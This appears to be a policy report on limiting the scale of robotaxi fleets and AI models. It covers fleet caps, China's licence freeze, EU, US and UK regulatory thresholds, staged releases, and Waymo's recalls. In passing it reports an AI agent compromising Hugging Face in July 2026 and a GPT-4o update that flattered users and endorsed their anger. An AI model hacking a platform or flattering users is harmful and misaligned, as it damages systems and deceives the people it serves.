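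Washington, D.C., which has no state government above it, considered a bill that would have allowed robotaxis by 2028 and limited them to 200 per company and 800 in total. The total limit would have limited congestion, and the company limit would have confined a fault in one operator's software to at most a quarter of the full fleet. Eight hundred cars would have been about 13 per square mile, roughly eleven times Waymo's density in its Denver service area. The bill died in committee on 12 November 2026, according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, so companies may still test cars there only with a person behind the wheel.

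The bill's sponsor, Charles Allen, had wanted to set limits before the fleets arrived, according to Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*. He said the city had let Uber and Lyft in without rules and should not repeat the mistake. Opponents said the technology was still in a test phase and also worried about drivers' jobs.

In 2017, San Francisco allowed each company to test three sidewalk delivery robots and capped the city's total at nine. Limits this low can keep sidewalks clear, but they leave almost no chance to learn what happens when many robots share a sidewalk.

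California's Public Utilities Commission grants permission to carry passengers by area. In January 2026, Waymo asked to serve a larger one. According to Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026), the commission suspended the request before approving it in August. The approved area covers 18 of the state's 58 counties, from Sonoma to San Diego, and contains about four in five Californians. Area permits suit hazards that differ between places, such as snow or tram tracks, but they don't stop a company from sending hundreds of cars into one district.

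California's Department of Motor Vehicles has also limited the size of a fleet it was worried about. In August 2023 a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine in San Francisco. At the department's request, Cruise halved its fleet there to at most 50 cars by day and 150 by night. Less than two months later another Cruise car dragged the pedestrian described earlier, and the department suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Halving the fleet had made such a crash less likely, but the remaining cars still ran the same software.

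### China's licence freeze

China stopped issuing new autonomous driving licences after the mass stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. In April, three government agencies, including the industry ministry, met officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot projects and told local governments to review their own safety. *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Straits Times report based on unnamed sources, says the freeze prevented companies from adding robotaxis, starting test projects or entering new cities. Baidu also had to suspend its service in Wuhan.

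The freeze applied to the whole industry because of a failure at one company. Pony.ai's services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen continued as normal, and so did WeRide's in China.

Chinese robotaxi fleets kept growing despite the regulatory pause. Pony.ai had more than 1,700 cars by 24 May, about 250 more than two months earlier, according to Caixin Global's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). WeRide's fleet in China grew from about 800 in late March to about 1,000 at the end of April. Some of this growth came before the pause. Companies may also have held unused licences, or cities may have applied the pause unevenly.

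Pony.ai's fleet figures suggest that the freeze had some effect. The company added about 125 cars a month in the two months to 24 May. Its fleet then grew from about 1,700 cars to 2,768 by 30 September, or about 250 a month. The faster growth may have had other causes, though, because the company had also raised its target for the year from 3,000 cars to 3,500, and the September total may include cars abroad.

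The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* reported that the industry-wide review ended in late June and some cities had begun issuing permits again. One of the first permits went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, where the local government had also lowered the barriers to entry. Wuhan residents had posted pictures of Baidu's cars on the streets since early July, some of them with safety drivers inside. Neither the government nor Baidu had published the cause of the stoppage by then.

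The freeze provides little evidence about safety because it applied to every Chinese company at once, leaving no comparison group, and because fleet-wide failures are too rare for three months without one to mean much. It does show that limits on new vehicles don't address faults in cars already on the road. If Pony.ai or WeRide had the same kind of fault as Baidu, more than 2,000 of their cars could have kept running with it throughout the freeze. Only the suspension in Wuhan removed cars that were already on the road.

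Regulators had frozen licences once before, in late 2024, when they stopped approvals for several months after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs. A company has less reason to spend money on avoiding a freeze if it can lose permission for political reasons or because of a competitor's failure. WeRide's chief executive, Tony Han, argued against blanket crackdowns and for an approach like aviation's, where regulators usually ground the type of airplane that has the fault.

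### Extra permits above a certain size

After the San Francisco blackout, Missy Cummings and Phil Koopman called for extra permits to ensure that operators can deal with large-scale failures, Insurance Journal reported. A company could still grow beyond a chosen fleet size, but it would first have to prove that it can deal with such failures, which a smaller operator would not have to do. Cummings and Koopman did not specify the size.

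In August 2025, the FAA proposed a similar approach for drones flown beyond the operator's sight. A delivery company could run up to 100 active drones under a simple permit, but not over the most densely populated areas. To fly more drones or to fly over denser areas, a company would need a certificate, which requires a formal system for managing safety.

A regulator of robotaxis would have to decide whether to count a company's cars nationally or by city. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars nationwide at the time of the blackout, and later had 60 in Denver. A national threshold would have required the extra permit even in Denver, where 60 cars are unlikely to paralyse the city. But a software fault can affect every city where the company operates, because they all receive the same update. A regulator could therefore set a local threshold for emergency planning and a national one for testing updates.

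The local threshold could depend on the operator's capacity to respond. At the rates in the earlier blackout example, one assistant can serve ten cars, so Waymo's 70 assistants would let it run about 700 cars in any area that could lose power at once. The company could raise its limit by hiring more assistants or building cars that need less help.

Congress is considering something similar for driverless trucks. In May 2026, a House committee voted 62 to 2 to approve a transport bill that would set up an advisory committee. Peters and colleagues list its possible topics, which include how many trucks one remote worker can be responsible for without reducing public safety.

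### The cost of delay

If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, limiting their number may lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves made this argument in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing self-driving cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, and in many the difference reached hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades. Kalra and Groves had to assume how safe the cars would be, because in 2017 self-driving cars had not driven enough miles for anyone to measure it.

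Waymo's record now allows a rough estimate of how many additional serious crashes a limit on its fleet would lead to. Its cars have had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about one fewer for every five million miles. If the fleet had 3,500 cars in spring 2026, each was driving at a rate of about 58,000 miles a year. Keeping 1,000 of these cars off the road for a year would lead to about 12 additional serious crashes, assuming that people would drive all those miles instead, on streets about as dangerous as the ones Waymo uses now.

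By the same calculation, 800 such cars in Washington would avoid about nine serious crashes a year. Ibrahim, in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, calls it absurd to prohibit vehicles that may save lives because they would compete with unionised labour. The figures support that argument for a company with Waymo's record. They don't measure how many lives would have been lost because of the bill's limits, since a city with no robotaxis would have gained from the first 800.

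Suppose a new company wants to bring 1,000 driverless cars into a city, and the regulator has little evidence about their safety. Admitting them for a year would prevent about 12 serious crashes if they are as safe as Waymo's, but cause about 12 more if they crash twice as often as human drivers. If the two cases seem equally likely, admitting all 1,000 at once has no expected safety benefit, and the regulator could soon learn from a smaller fleet which is true. The potential harm from a fleet-wide failure would be another reason to start small.

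A serious failure can also delay the benefits for everyone. Cruise never recovered from the 2023 crash and later stopped operating, and Baidu's stoppage held up licences for all of its Chinese competitors. Supporters of rapid growth should count these delays. Their argument is also weaker for robots that don't replace a dangerous human activity. A sidewalk robot that replaces a person delivering food on foot saves few lives, so a city loses less by making its operator wait.

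A limit does not restrict a company that is still too small to reach it, as is true of Zoox under the federal limit and probably of Tesla in Nevada.

### What a small fleet can prove

Critics of limits also point out that a company needs cars on the road to drive the miles that would prove they are safe. The table shows what a company could establish in three months with fleets of different sizes if each car drove as far as Waymo's do. The last column uses the rule of three and assumes that the fleet has no crashes of the relevant kind.

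| Cars | Miles in three months | What a clean record would show, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 million | Nothing useful, since even ordinary crashes could be five times as frequent as among human drivers |
| 100 | 1.5 million | Police-reported crashes are rarer than among human drivers |
| 1,000 | 15 million | Serious-injury crashes are no more frequent than among human drivers |
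| 20,000 | 290 million | Deaths are no more frequent than among human drivers |

Even a good fleet would have some ordinary crashes. At Waymo's rate, 100 cars would have about two over three months, so a regulator would have to accept a few crashes and perhaps require more miles of driving.

The objection is strongest for very small limits. Ten cars can reveal unsafe drop-offs, poor contact with the fire service or confusion at construction sites, but a regulator would learn little about crashes from a fleet kept at ten for years. The federal limit is high enough to avoid this problem for injuries. A maker's 2,500 cars would drive about 146 million miles a year, more than enough to compare their serious crashes with those of human drivers. That would not be enough to compare deaths. A regulator who insisted on proof about deaths before allowing 20,000 cars would probably wait for years, so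 serious injuries are the best available substitute.

### Choosing the numbers

Any fixed limit on fleet size is somewhat arbitrary, because adding the 2,500th car changes a fleet no more than adding the 2,499th did. The American exemption law dates from a 1972 text that Congress wrote with conventional cars in mind. Nevada's limits of 65, 100, 10 and 5,000 cars, all set within 14 months, follow no obvious rule.

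Fleet limits are arbitrary in the same way as speed limits, which still work because drivers know them in advance and the police can check who obeys them. A company that reaches its fleet limit also has to return to the regulator, who can look at the evidence before allowing more robots. The exact number matters less if that review is serious, but even a carefully calculated limit achieves little if the regulator grants every request.

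Regulators can also give reasons for the fleet limits they set. The table of clean records suggests that 100 and 1,000 cars are useful points to pause, because each allows a new kind of comparison with human drivers. Capacity to clear the streets gives a separate limit for each city. The regulator can use the lower of the two limits, so that a company needs both enough helpers and evidence that its cars rarely crash before it can expand.

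### Steps in a staged plan

The existing rules already contain most parts of a sound staged plan, though no regulator described here has combined them all. Such a plan could work as follows.

1. **Publish the conditions first.** Before the first car arrives, the regulator states the fleet size at each step, the area, and the results needed to move on. The results should include serious crashes, ordinary crashes and blocked emergency vehicles, because a fleet can do well on one and badly on another.
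2. **Begin with a small fleet.** Ten or 20 cars, at first with a person on board, work in a limited area. The aim is to find obvious problems and to test contacts with the police and fire service.
3. **Grow by a fixed multiple.** Each step might triple the number of cars. The operator then never runs a fleet more than three times as large as one it has already managed.
4. **Hold each step for long enough.** The cars should drive enough miles to support the required comparison, and the period should include at least one major software release. A step completed entirely in dry weather shows little about snow.
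5. **Test a mass stoppage.** The operator cuts the network connection of a group of cars and makes many of them ask for help at once. The regulator measures how long the streets stay blocked and allows a larger fleet only if the result is good enough for it.
6. **Say in advance when the fleet must shrink.** If the results exceed a limit, the company returns to the previous step until it has found the cause. A fault shared by all cars may require a complete suspension, since a smaller fleet would still have it.
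7. **Repeat part of the process after major changes.** A new vehicle model, a new kind of weather or a new city sends the company back a step or two. It need not start again from ten cars, because its earlier record still counts for something.

If the limit tripled at each step, a company that started at ten cars would go to 30, 90, 270, 810 and then 2,430. At three months per step, this would take 15 months, whereas Nevada raised Tesla's limit from 10 to 5,000 in 24 days. A company with a long record elsewhere could start higher. Waymo, for instance, has shown that it can run thousands of cars, so ten cars in a new city would mostly test local conditions, and three months might be longer than necessary.

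The plan is weakest against failures that nobody has imagined. A fleet could pass every step and then face a combination of events that no drill included, such as an earthquake during a faulty update. Drills can improve the response to such an event, but they can't establish how often it will happen. A regulator that fears a very severe shared failure therefore has a reason to keep a limit even on a company with an excellent crash record.

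Reviews and drills also need staff, and a regulator that approves every request within weeks may have too few. Nevada can pay for staff with a yearly levy on each robotaxi company, based on the company's revenue in the state. The regulator must spend the money on regulating these companies, so its budget will grow with the business it supervises.

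## Setting extra duties for AI systems with very many users

Regulators limit robot fleets by capping the number of vehicles or restricting which streets they may use. Europe and the United States have no equivalent limits for AI models, so a developer there can usually go from a thousand users to a hundred million without asking permission. Instead, lawmakers set thresholds above which developers take on duties beyond the ordinary product rules. These thresholds may be based on the number of users, the computing power used to develop a model, the developer's revenue, or how heavily other firms depend on a supplier.

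### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks competently and be built into other firms' products. As a guide, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with at least 10²³ calculations and can generate language, images or video, though smaller models can also qualify (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

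The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the Act's definitions, sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

1. The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
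3. It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer through the firms that build on the model to their customers.

The third condition covers a kind of shared cause. If 300 clinics use software built on the same model, and that model gives wrong advice about a drug dose, the same error can reach patients at all 300.

The first condition seems to exclude a mediocre model with 200 million users. But *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, treats a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" as an alternative to high capability. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise includes models with "an equivalent impact". A preamble helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so a developer whose model the Commission classified solely because of its user numbers would have a serious argument against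 the decision.

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model can enter the category in two ways. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days. The amendments of July 2026 left this threshold unchanged.

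The Commission can also classify a model by decision, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. An annex lists the criteria, and Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, quote the two that concern reach. One is the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no threshold. The other is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Commission must presume that it does once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. That presumption settles only one criterion, and the Commission also weighs others, such as the model's training data, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

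Computing power has a large advantage over user numbers as a threshold because the developer knows the figure before release, so the duties can apply from the first day. A user threshold would also miss harms that need hardly any users. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports one such case from July 2026, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. The AI Act might also miss a similar event during development, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

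The disadvantage of judging a model by the computing power used to train it is that this figure is the same whether 50 people or 500 million later use the model. Röttger and colleagues, whose study the Commission's research centre published, argue that wide use creates risks even when a model is far less advanced than the leading ones. A political or racial bias that barely affects one conversation can shift public opinion across millions of them. They consider such harms less severe than those from dangerous capabilities, but almost certainly already happening.

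Röttger and colleagues propose that companies report each month how many people use each model, counting only people who send more than a minimum number of requests. A company would start reporting at thousands of users, and a model's reach would count towards systemic risk once it had millions. They accept that this would burden more companies and that regulators would need expertise in social effects as well as in weapons and hacking.

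Their claim that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes" is less convincing. They consider only gradual influence on what people believe and set aside models used in infrastructure, healthcare or finance. Reach also increases the danger from a fault or security hole that affects every copy at once, which can do damage within an hour.

### Duties and enforcement

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, and protect it against theft and hacking. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level and report serious incidents without undue delay. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission expects developers of the most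 advanced models to address chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Of the items on that list, only manipulation and fundamental rights come close to the harms that Röttger and colleagues describe. The same duties apply to a model with a million users as to one with a billion, although an honest risk assessment should reach different results for the two.

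These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections, restrict a model's access to the EU market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On 29 August the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked about safety, security, independent testing and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The Commission has not named the recipients. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.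 If a developer's answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began. That is few for models that several companies update many times a year.

### Forty-five million users

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, relies on user numbers instead. A platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can receive extra duties. The European Commission applied this rule to ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was the first chatbot designated, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, and OpenAI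 had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of its search function.

By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to minors, mental well-being, elections and public security, among others. It must also pay for an outside audit every year and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue. The designation covers the service, so it still applies if OpenAI replaces the model behind it.

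The threshold counts people who use ChatGPT to search, although many people use it only to chat. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say it remains open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They see a case for treating that function as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. A companion chatbot that neither searches the web nor shares content between users might escape the rule, however many people use it.

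The threshold of 45 million users is as arbitrary as a limit on cars. If 45 million users each received one reply a month, about 2,300 replies a month would reinforce delusional beliefs at GPT-5.4's rate. A service with 44 million users would produce nearly as many but have no extra duties. Regulators also designate a service only after it has become very large, and the company then has four months to comply.

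### Computing power and revenue in American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It places its heaviest duties on developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes the same approach.

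A revenue test is easy for a regulator to check and spares universities and start-ups that could hardly afford the paperwork. But revenue measures a company's ability to pay and is a poor guide to how dangerous its products are. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may earn nothing from it while millions of people use it.

California's definition of catastrophic risk also limits what the law can do about scale, because it covers only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model's bad advice harmed 200 people separately over a year, a developer could argue that these were 200 incidents, much as the police would record 100 crashes caused by a bad robotaxi update as separate, ordinary crashes.

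### Supervising the supplier that many firms depend on

Financial regulators worry about size for a different reason. If thousands of banks and insurers rent computers from the same cloud company, its failure can stop them all, even if each has managed its own risks well. Since January 2025 the UK has had rules for "critical third parties". The finance ministry, HM Treasury, can designate a supplier if the failure of its services could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then supervise those services directly. The supplier must assess itself every year, test how it would cope with severe disruptions and rehearse its response to incidents. The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) stresses that banks remain responsible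 for their own arrangements.

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and went to cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Five more followed on 17 November, according to Wraight's (2026) *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* lists the other three as Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply payment and other financial technology. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* reports that the EU has designated 19 suppliers under a similar law.

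Britain's nine designations include no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do sell access to AI models through their clouds, but the supervision covers only services that matter to the whole financial system, which may not include those models. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

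Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, expected major AI providers to be on the list by the end of 2026. They give two reasons for supervising these providers. One is concentration, since critical functions depend on a handful of model and cloud companies. The other is correlated behaviour. If many firms use agents built on similar models and trained on overlapping data, the agents may settle on the same strategy without any agreement between them. In a falling market, they could all sell within moments of each other. Competition law would not cover this, because it forbids coordination and the firms would not have coordinated.

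This second argument needs more evidence than Reed and colleagues offer. They assume people act alike only on purpose, but in bank runs people also copy each other out of fear. They present no data on agents in real markets, and in the experiment mentioned earlier, language models followed the crowd less than finance professionals did. However, the evidence that different models make the same mistakes supports their concern. Microsoft, which funded their work, is one of the designated suppliers.

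Reed and colleagues also see practical obstacles. Most of the AI companies are foreign, and their governments may object to British supervision. If regulators in every country and industry supervised AI developers, each developer would face dozens of overlapping sets of rules. Regulators may also lack the skill to find a systemic risk in the reports they receive, so Reed and colleagues suggest requiring the AI companies to do that analysis themselves. The companies know their models best, but they also have the most to lose if the analysis finds an alarming risk.

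This kind of supervision also works only if there is a supplier to supervise. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents from many organisations interacting on the open internet, where no central authority governs them and failures can appear across a whole population of agents.

### Staged release of AI models

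Developers can also limit scale themselves. In a *staged release*, a developer first gives a model to its own staff and chosen testers, then to a small share of its users, and finally to everyone. The table assumes that the developer checks every reply and recognises every failure. The last column uses the rule of three.

| Stage | Replies in one week | Rarest failure it would have a 95% chance of seeing |
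|---|---|---|
| 1,000 testers, 50 replies each | 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 replies |
| 1% of 1.2 billion users, 10 replies each | 120 million | 1 in 40 million |
| All 1.2 billion users, 10 replies each | 12 billion | 1 in 4 billion |

A failure that occurs once in 40 million replies would appear about three times in the 1% stage and 300 times a week after full release. The 1% stage is therefore valuable if someone notices those three failures.

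OpenAI nearly caught a problem this way in April 2025, when it tried an update to its GPT-4o model on a small group of users. They seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it to everyone, although some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off. The update flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The trial was large enough to reveal the flattery, but it measured whether users liked the update, and people tend to like flattery.

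Some harms don't show up in a short trial of any size. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop. Attackers have little reason to study a model until many people use it. When only 1% of users have a new model, few banks or hospitals have rebuilt their systems around it, so the trial shows almost nothing about what would happen if the model failed for all of them at once.

The people in the first stage may also use the model differently from everyone else. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 as four versions of increasing size over nine months, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake text. When it released the largest version, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, but until then the public had only had the smaller versions, which were less useful for producing fake text. OpenAI also published each version for download, so it could not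 have taken one back if the evidence had changed.

The AI Act does not require developers to release models in stages. Its duties start when a developer first supplies a model commercially in the EU, whether for payment or free, so a paid trial with 50 companies triggers them just as a release to everyone would. After that, the developer decides when to move from one stage to the next.

### A small model in 20 million homes

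A hypothetical company trains a small language model with 10²⁴ operations and earns $80 million a year by licensing it to 40 makers of home hubs. The hubs respond to speech and control heating and door locks. Within two years, 20 million are in use in homes in continental Europe. The model runs on the hub, which contacts the company only to fetch updates.

One night a faulty update makes the hubs switch on the heating. If a tenth of them each start a two-kilowatt electric heater, electricity demand rises by four gigawatts at once. The continental grid keeps about three gigawatts of fast reserve for sudden losses of supply or demand, so the fault could disturb the power supply of people who don't own a hub.

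| Trigger | Threshold | The hub company | Extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (EU AI Act) | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁴ | No |
| Business users (annex to the AI Act) | 10,000 registered | 40 | Only if the Commission decides so |
| Users (EU Digital Services Act) | 45 million a month, on a platform or search engine | About 45 million people, but a hub is neither | No |
| Computing power and revenue (California) | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million | 10²⁴ and $80 million | No |
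| Dependence (UK critical third parties) | A failure could threaten the financial system | No customers in finance | No |

Lowering the computing threshold to 10²⁴ would cover the hub company, along with many developers whose models hardly anyone uses. A revenue test alone would miss the company until it had grown sixfold. The user-counting method that Röttger and colleagues propose would record no users, because people don't register with the company and their requests never reach its servers. Röttger and colleagues set aside models that individuals run privately because they expected the numbers to be small.

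The Commission could still classify the model by decision, and the resulting duty to test it against attacks would be useful. But the Commission would first have to notice a company that exceeds none of the numerical thresholds, then defend the claim that a small model poses a risk "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Ordinary product rules, including the EU's cybersecurity law for connected devices, would also apply, but they concern the safety of each hub more than the effect of all the hubs acting together.

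The British test for dependence comes closest, because it is based on what would happen if the supplier failed. It has no numerical threshold that a company could stay just below, and it does not depend on the model's capability, but it covers only finance. A wider version could use a simple count to decide which suppliers must assess the effects of a failure. For example, any supplier whose model takes updates in more than a million devices could be required to describe in writing what would happen if every device misbehaved in the same hour. A maker of talking toys could probably do this quickly. The hub company would have to calculate the four gigawatts, and a regulator could then require it to send updates to a few homes at a time.

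## Monitoring a fleet and correcting it after failures

Some faults appear only after a company has put its fleet into service, even if a regulator has carefully staged the fleet's growth. When an incident occurs, the company reports it, the regulator investigates whether a defect caused it, the company applies a remedy, and one of them checks that the remedy worked.

The recall process comes from ordinary cars. When a carmaker recalls a model with a defective airbag, it estimates how many cars have the part, writes to the owners and waits for them to visit a garage. Many owners never do, so the regulator mainly checks how many cars have been repaired.

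Waymo's cars share software, and its recall filings list each defect as present in 100% of vehicles, so one incident is evidence about the whole fleet. Waymo also owns all the cars and can update them within days, sometimes before it files the recall. In such cases the recall only formally declares that a safety defect existed. The share of cars repaired is then a poor measure of whether the new software works, because it soon reaches 100% either way. The regulator has to check whether the cars still behave in the way that led to the recall.

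### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the American crash-reporting rules. It took effect in June 2025 and lasts three years. Robotaxi operators have five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, a vehicle needed a tow, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Operators must report milder crashes monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, along with some that cause less damage, such as those in which the robotaxi was the only vehicle.

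This order defines a crash as an event involving a physical impact. It also covers crashes to which a robotaxi's braking or steering contributed, even if the robotaxi itself hit nothing. It does not require companies to report a robotaxi that blocks a fire station, passes a school bus illegally or drives through a construction site if no collision results. Waymo therefore did not have to report the mass stoppage in San Francisco under this order, except for any collisions it led to. NHTSA can investigate such incidents, but it has to learn about them from another source.

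Different kinds of reports led NHTSA to open two investigations of Waymo. It opened the first on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It opened the second on 28 January 2026 after a mandatory crash report that a Waymo car had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

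Before June 2025, operators had to report every crash of an automated vehicle, however minor. AAMVA, which represents state motor vehicle agencies, objects in its *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026) that a light collision in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi may now go unreported. It argues that such a crash can show that the software failed to notice an approaching vehicle, and that a cluster of them can be an early sign of a shared defect. The objection has some force because Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is smallest in rear-end crashes, where its cars are usually the ones hit.

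Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written description of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants descriptions of crashes on public roads released in nearly all cases. For fleets, the software version matters just as much, because outsiders need it to see whether crashes increased after a particular release.

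Consumer Reports also criticises the rule for requiring companies to report only the incidents they have learned of. Ford collected data from cars with its driver assistance system but did not use it to detect crashes. It learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, from federal investigators. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its vehicles to be required to look for crashes. Robotaxi operators already watch their cars closely, so this gap matters more for privately owned automated cars.

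Reports are also easy to misread without mileage data. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, although its crash rate per mile was falling.

### Waymo's recalls from 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because they could hit gates and chains, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The company had replaced the faulty software six months earlier. The table shows the five recalls that followed.

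| Fault | Recall and number of vehicles | Incidents behind the recall | Remedy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025, 3,067 | 12 police citations | New software, 5 to 17 November 2025 | More violations, at least until January 2026 |
| Entering flooded roads | May 2026, 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and when cars drive, from 20 April | Service paused in Georgia and Texas in May |
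| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026, 3,871 | 13 entries | New software, 16 to 29 June | 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | November 2026, 4,488 | The same 11 | No freeway driving until Waymo has a repair | Repair still in development |
| Misunderstanding police hand signals | November 2026, 4,488 | 1 crash | New software, mid-September to 6 November | Too early to judge |

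### School buses

A software release caused the first school bus violations. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do, and by mid-September most of the fleet had it. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus now calculated that they were in its way, so they drove on while its stop arm was still out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), engineers found the cause in October, and none of the violations led to a collision.

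The fault came from an update that made a previously harmless feature dangerous, not from an old flaw exposed by a larger fleet or from entering new places. But the size of the fleet did determine how quickly anyone noticed. Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, so the 12 citations in the seven weeks from 25 September work out to one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a fleet of 100 cars would have received one about every 11 weeks. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it also reasoned from mileage. School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing* quotes the agency's view that, given the miles driven, earlier incidents of the same kind were very likely.

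The school district in Austin counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils travelled to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would do so (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Evidently it did not, because the district repeated its request in January. By then the district had counted 24 violations, one of them on 12 January (Ekbatani 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The NTSB, which is also investigating, lists another on 14 January that involved a bus for pupils with special needs. In one January case, a remote assistant wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. New driving software could not by itself have prevented that case.

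NHTSA began formally checking the repair in November 2026, about a year after Waymo had installed it. The agency was examining 2,895 vehicles and said that most of the reported incidents had happened after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Later changes may have fixed what the repair did not, but the lack of citations is fairly weak evidence of this, because the police don't see every violation and schools close for the summer.

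Waymo wants to discuss how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. A regulator could keep a recall open until the dangerous behaviour stops, however many software versions that takes.

### Flooded roads

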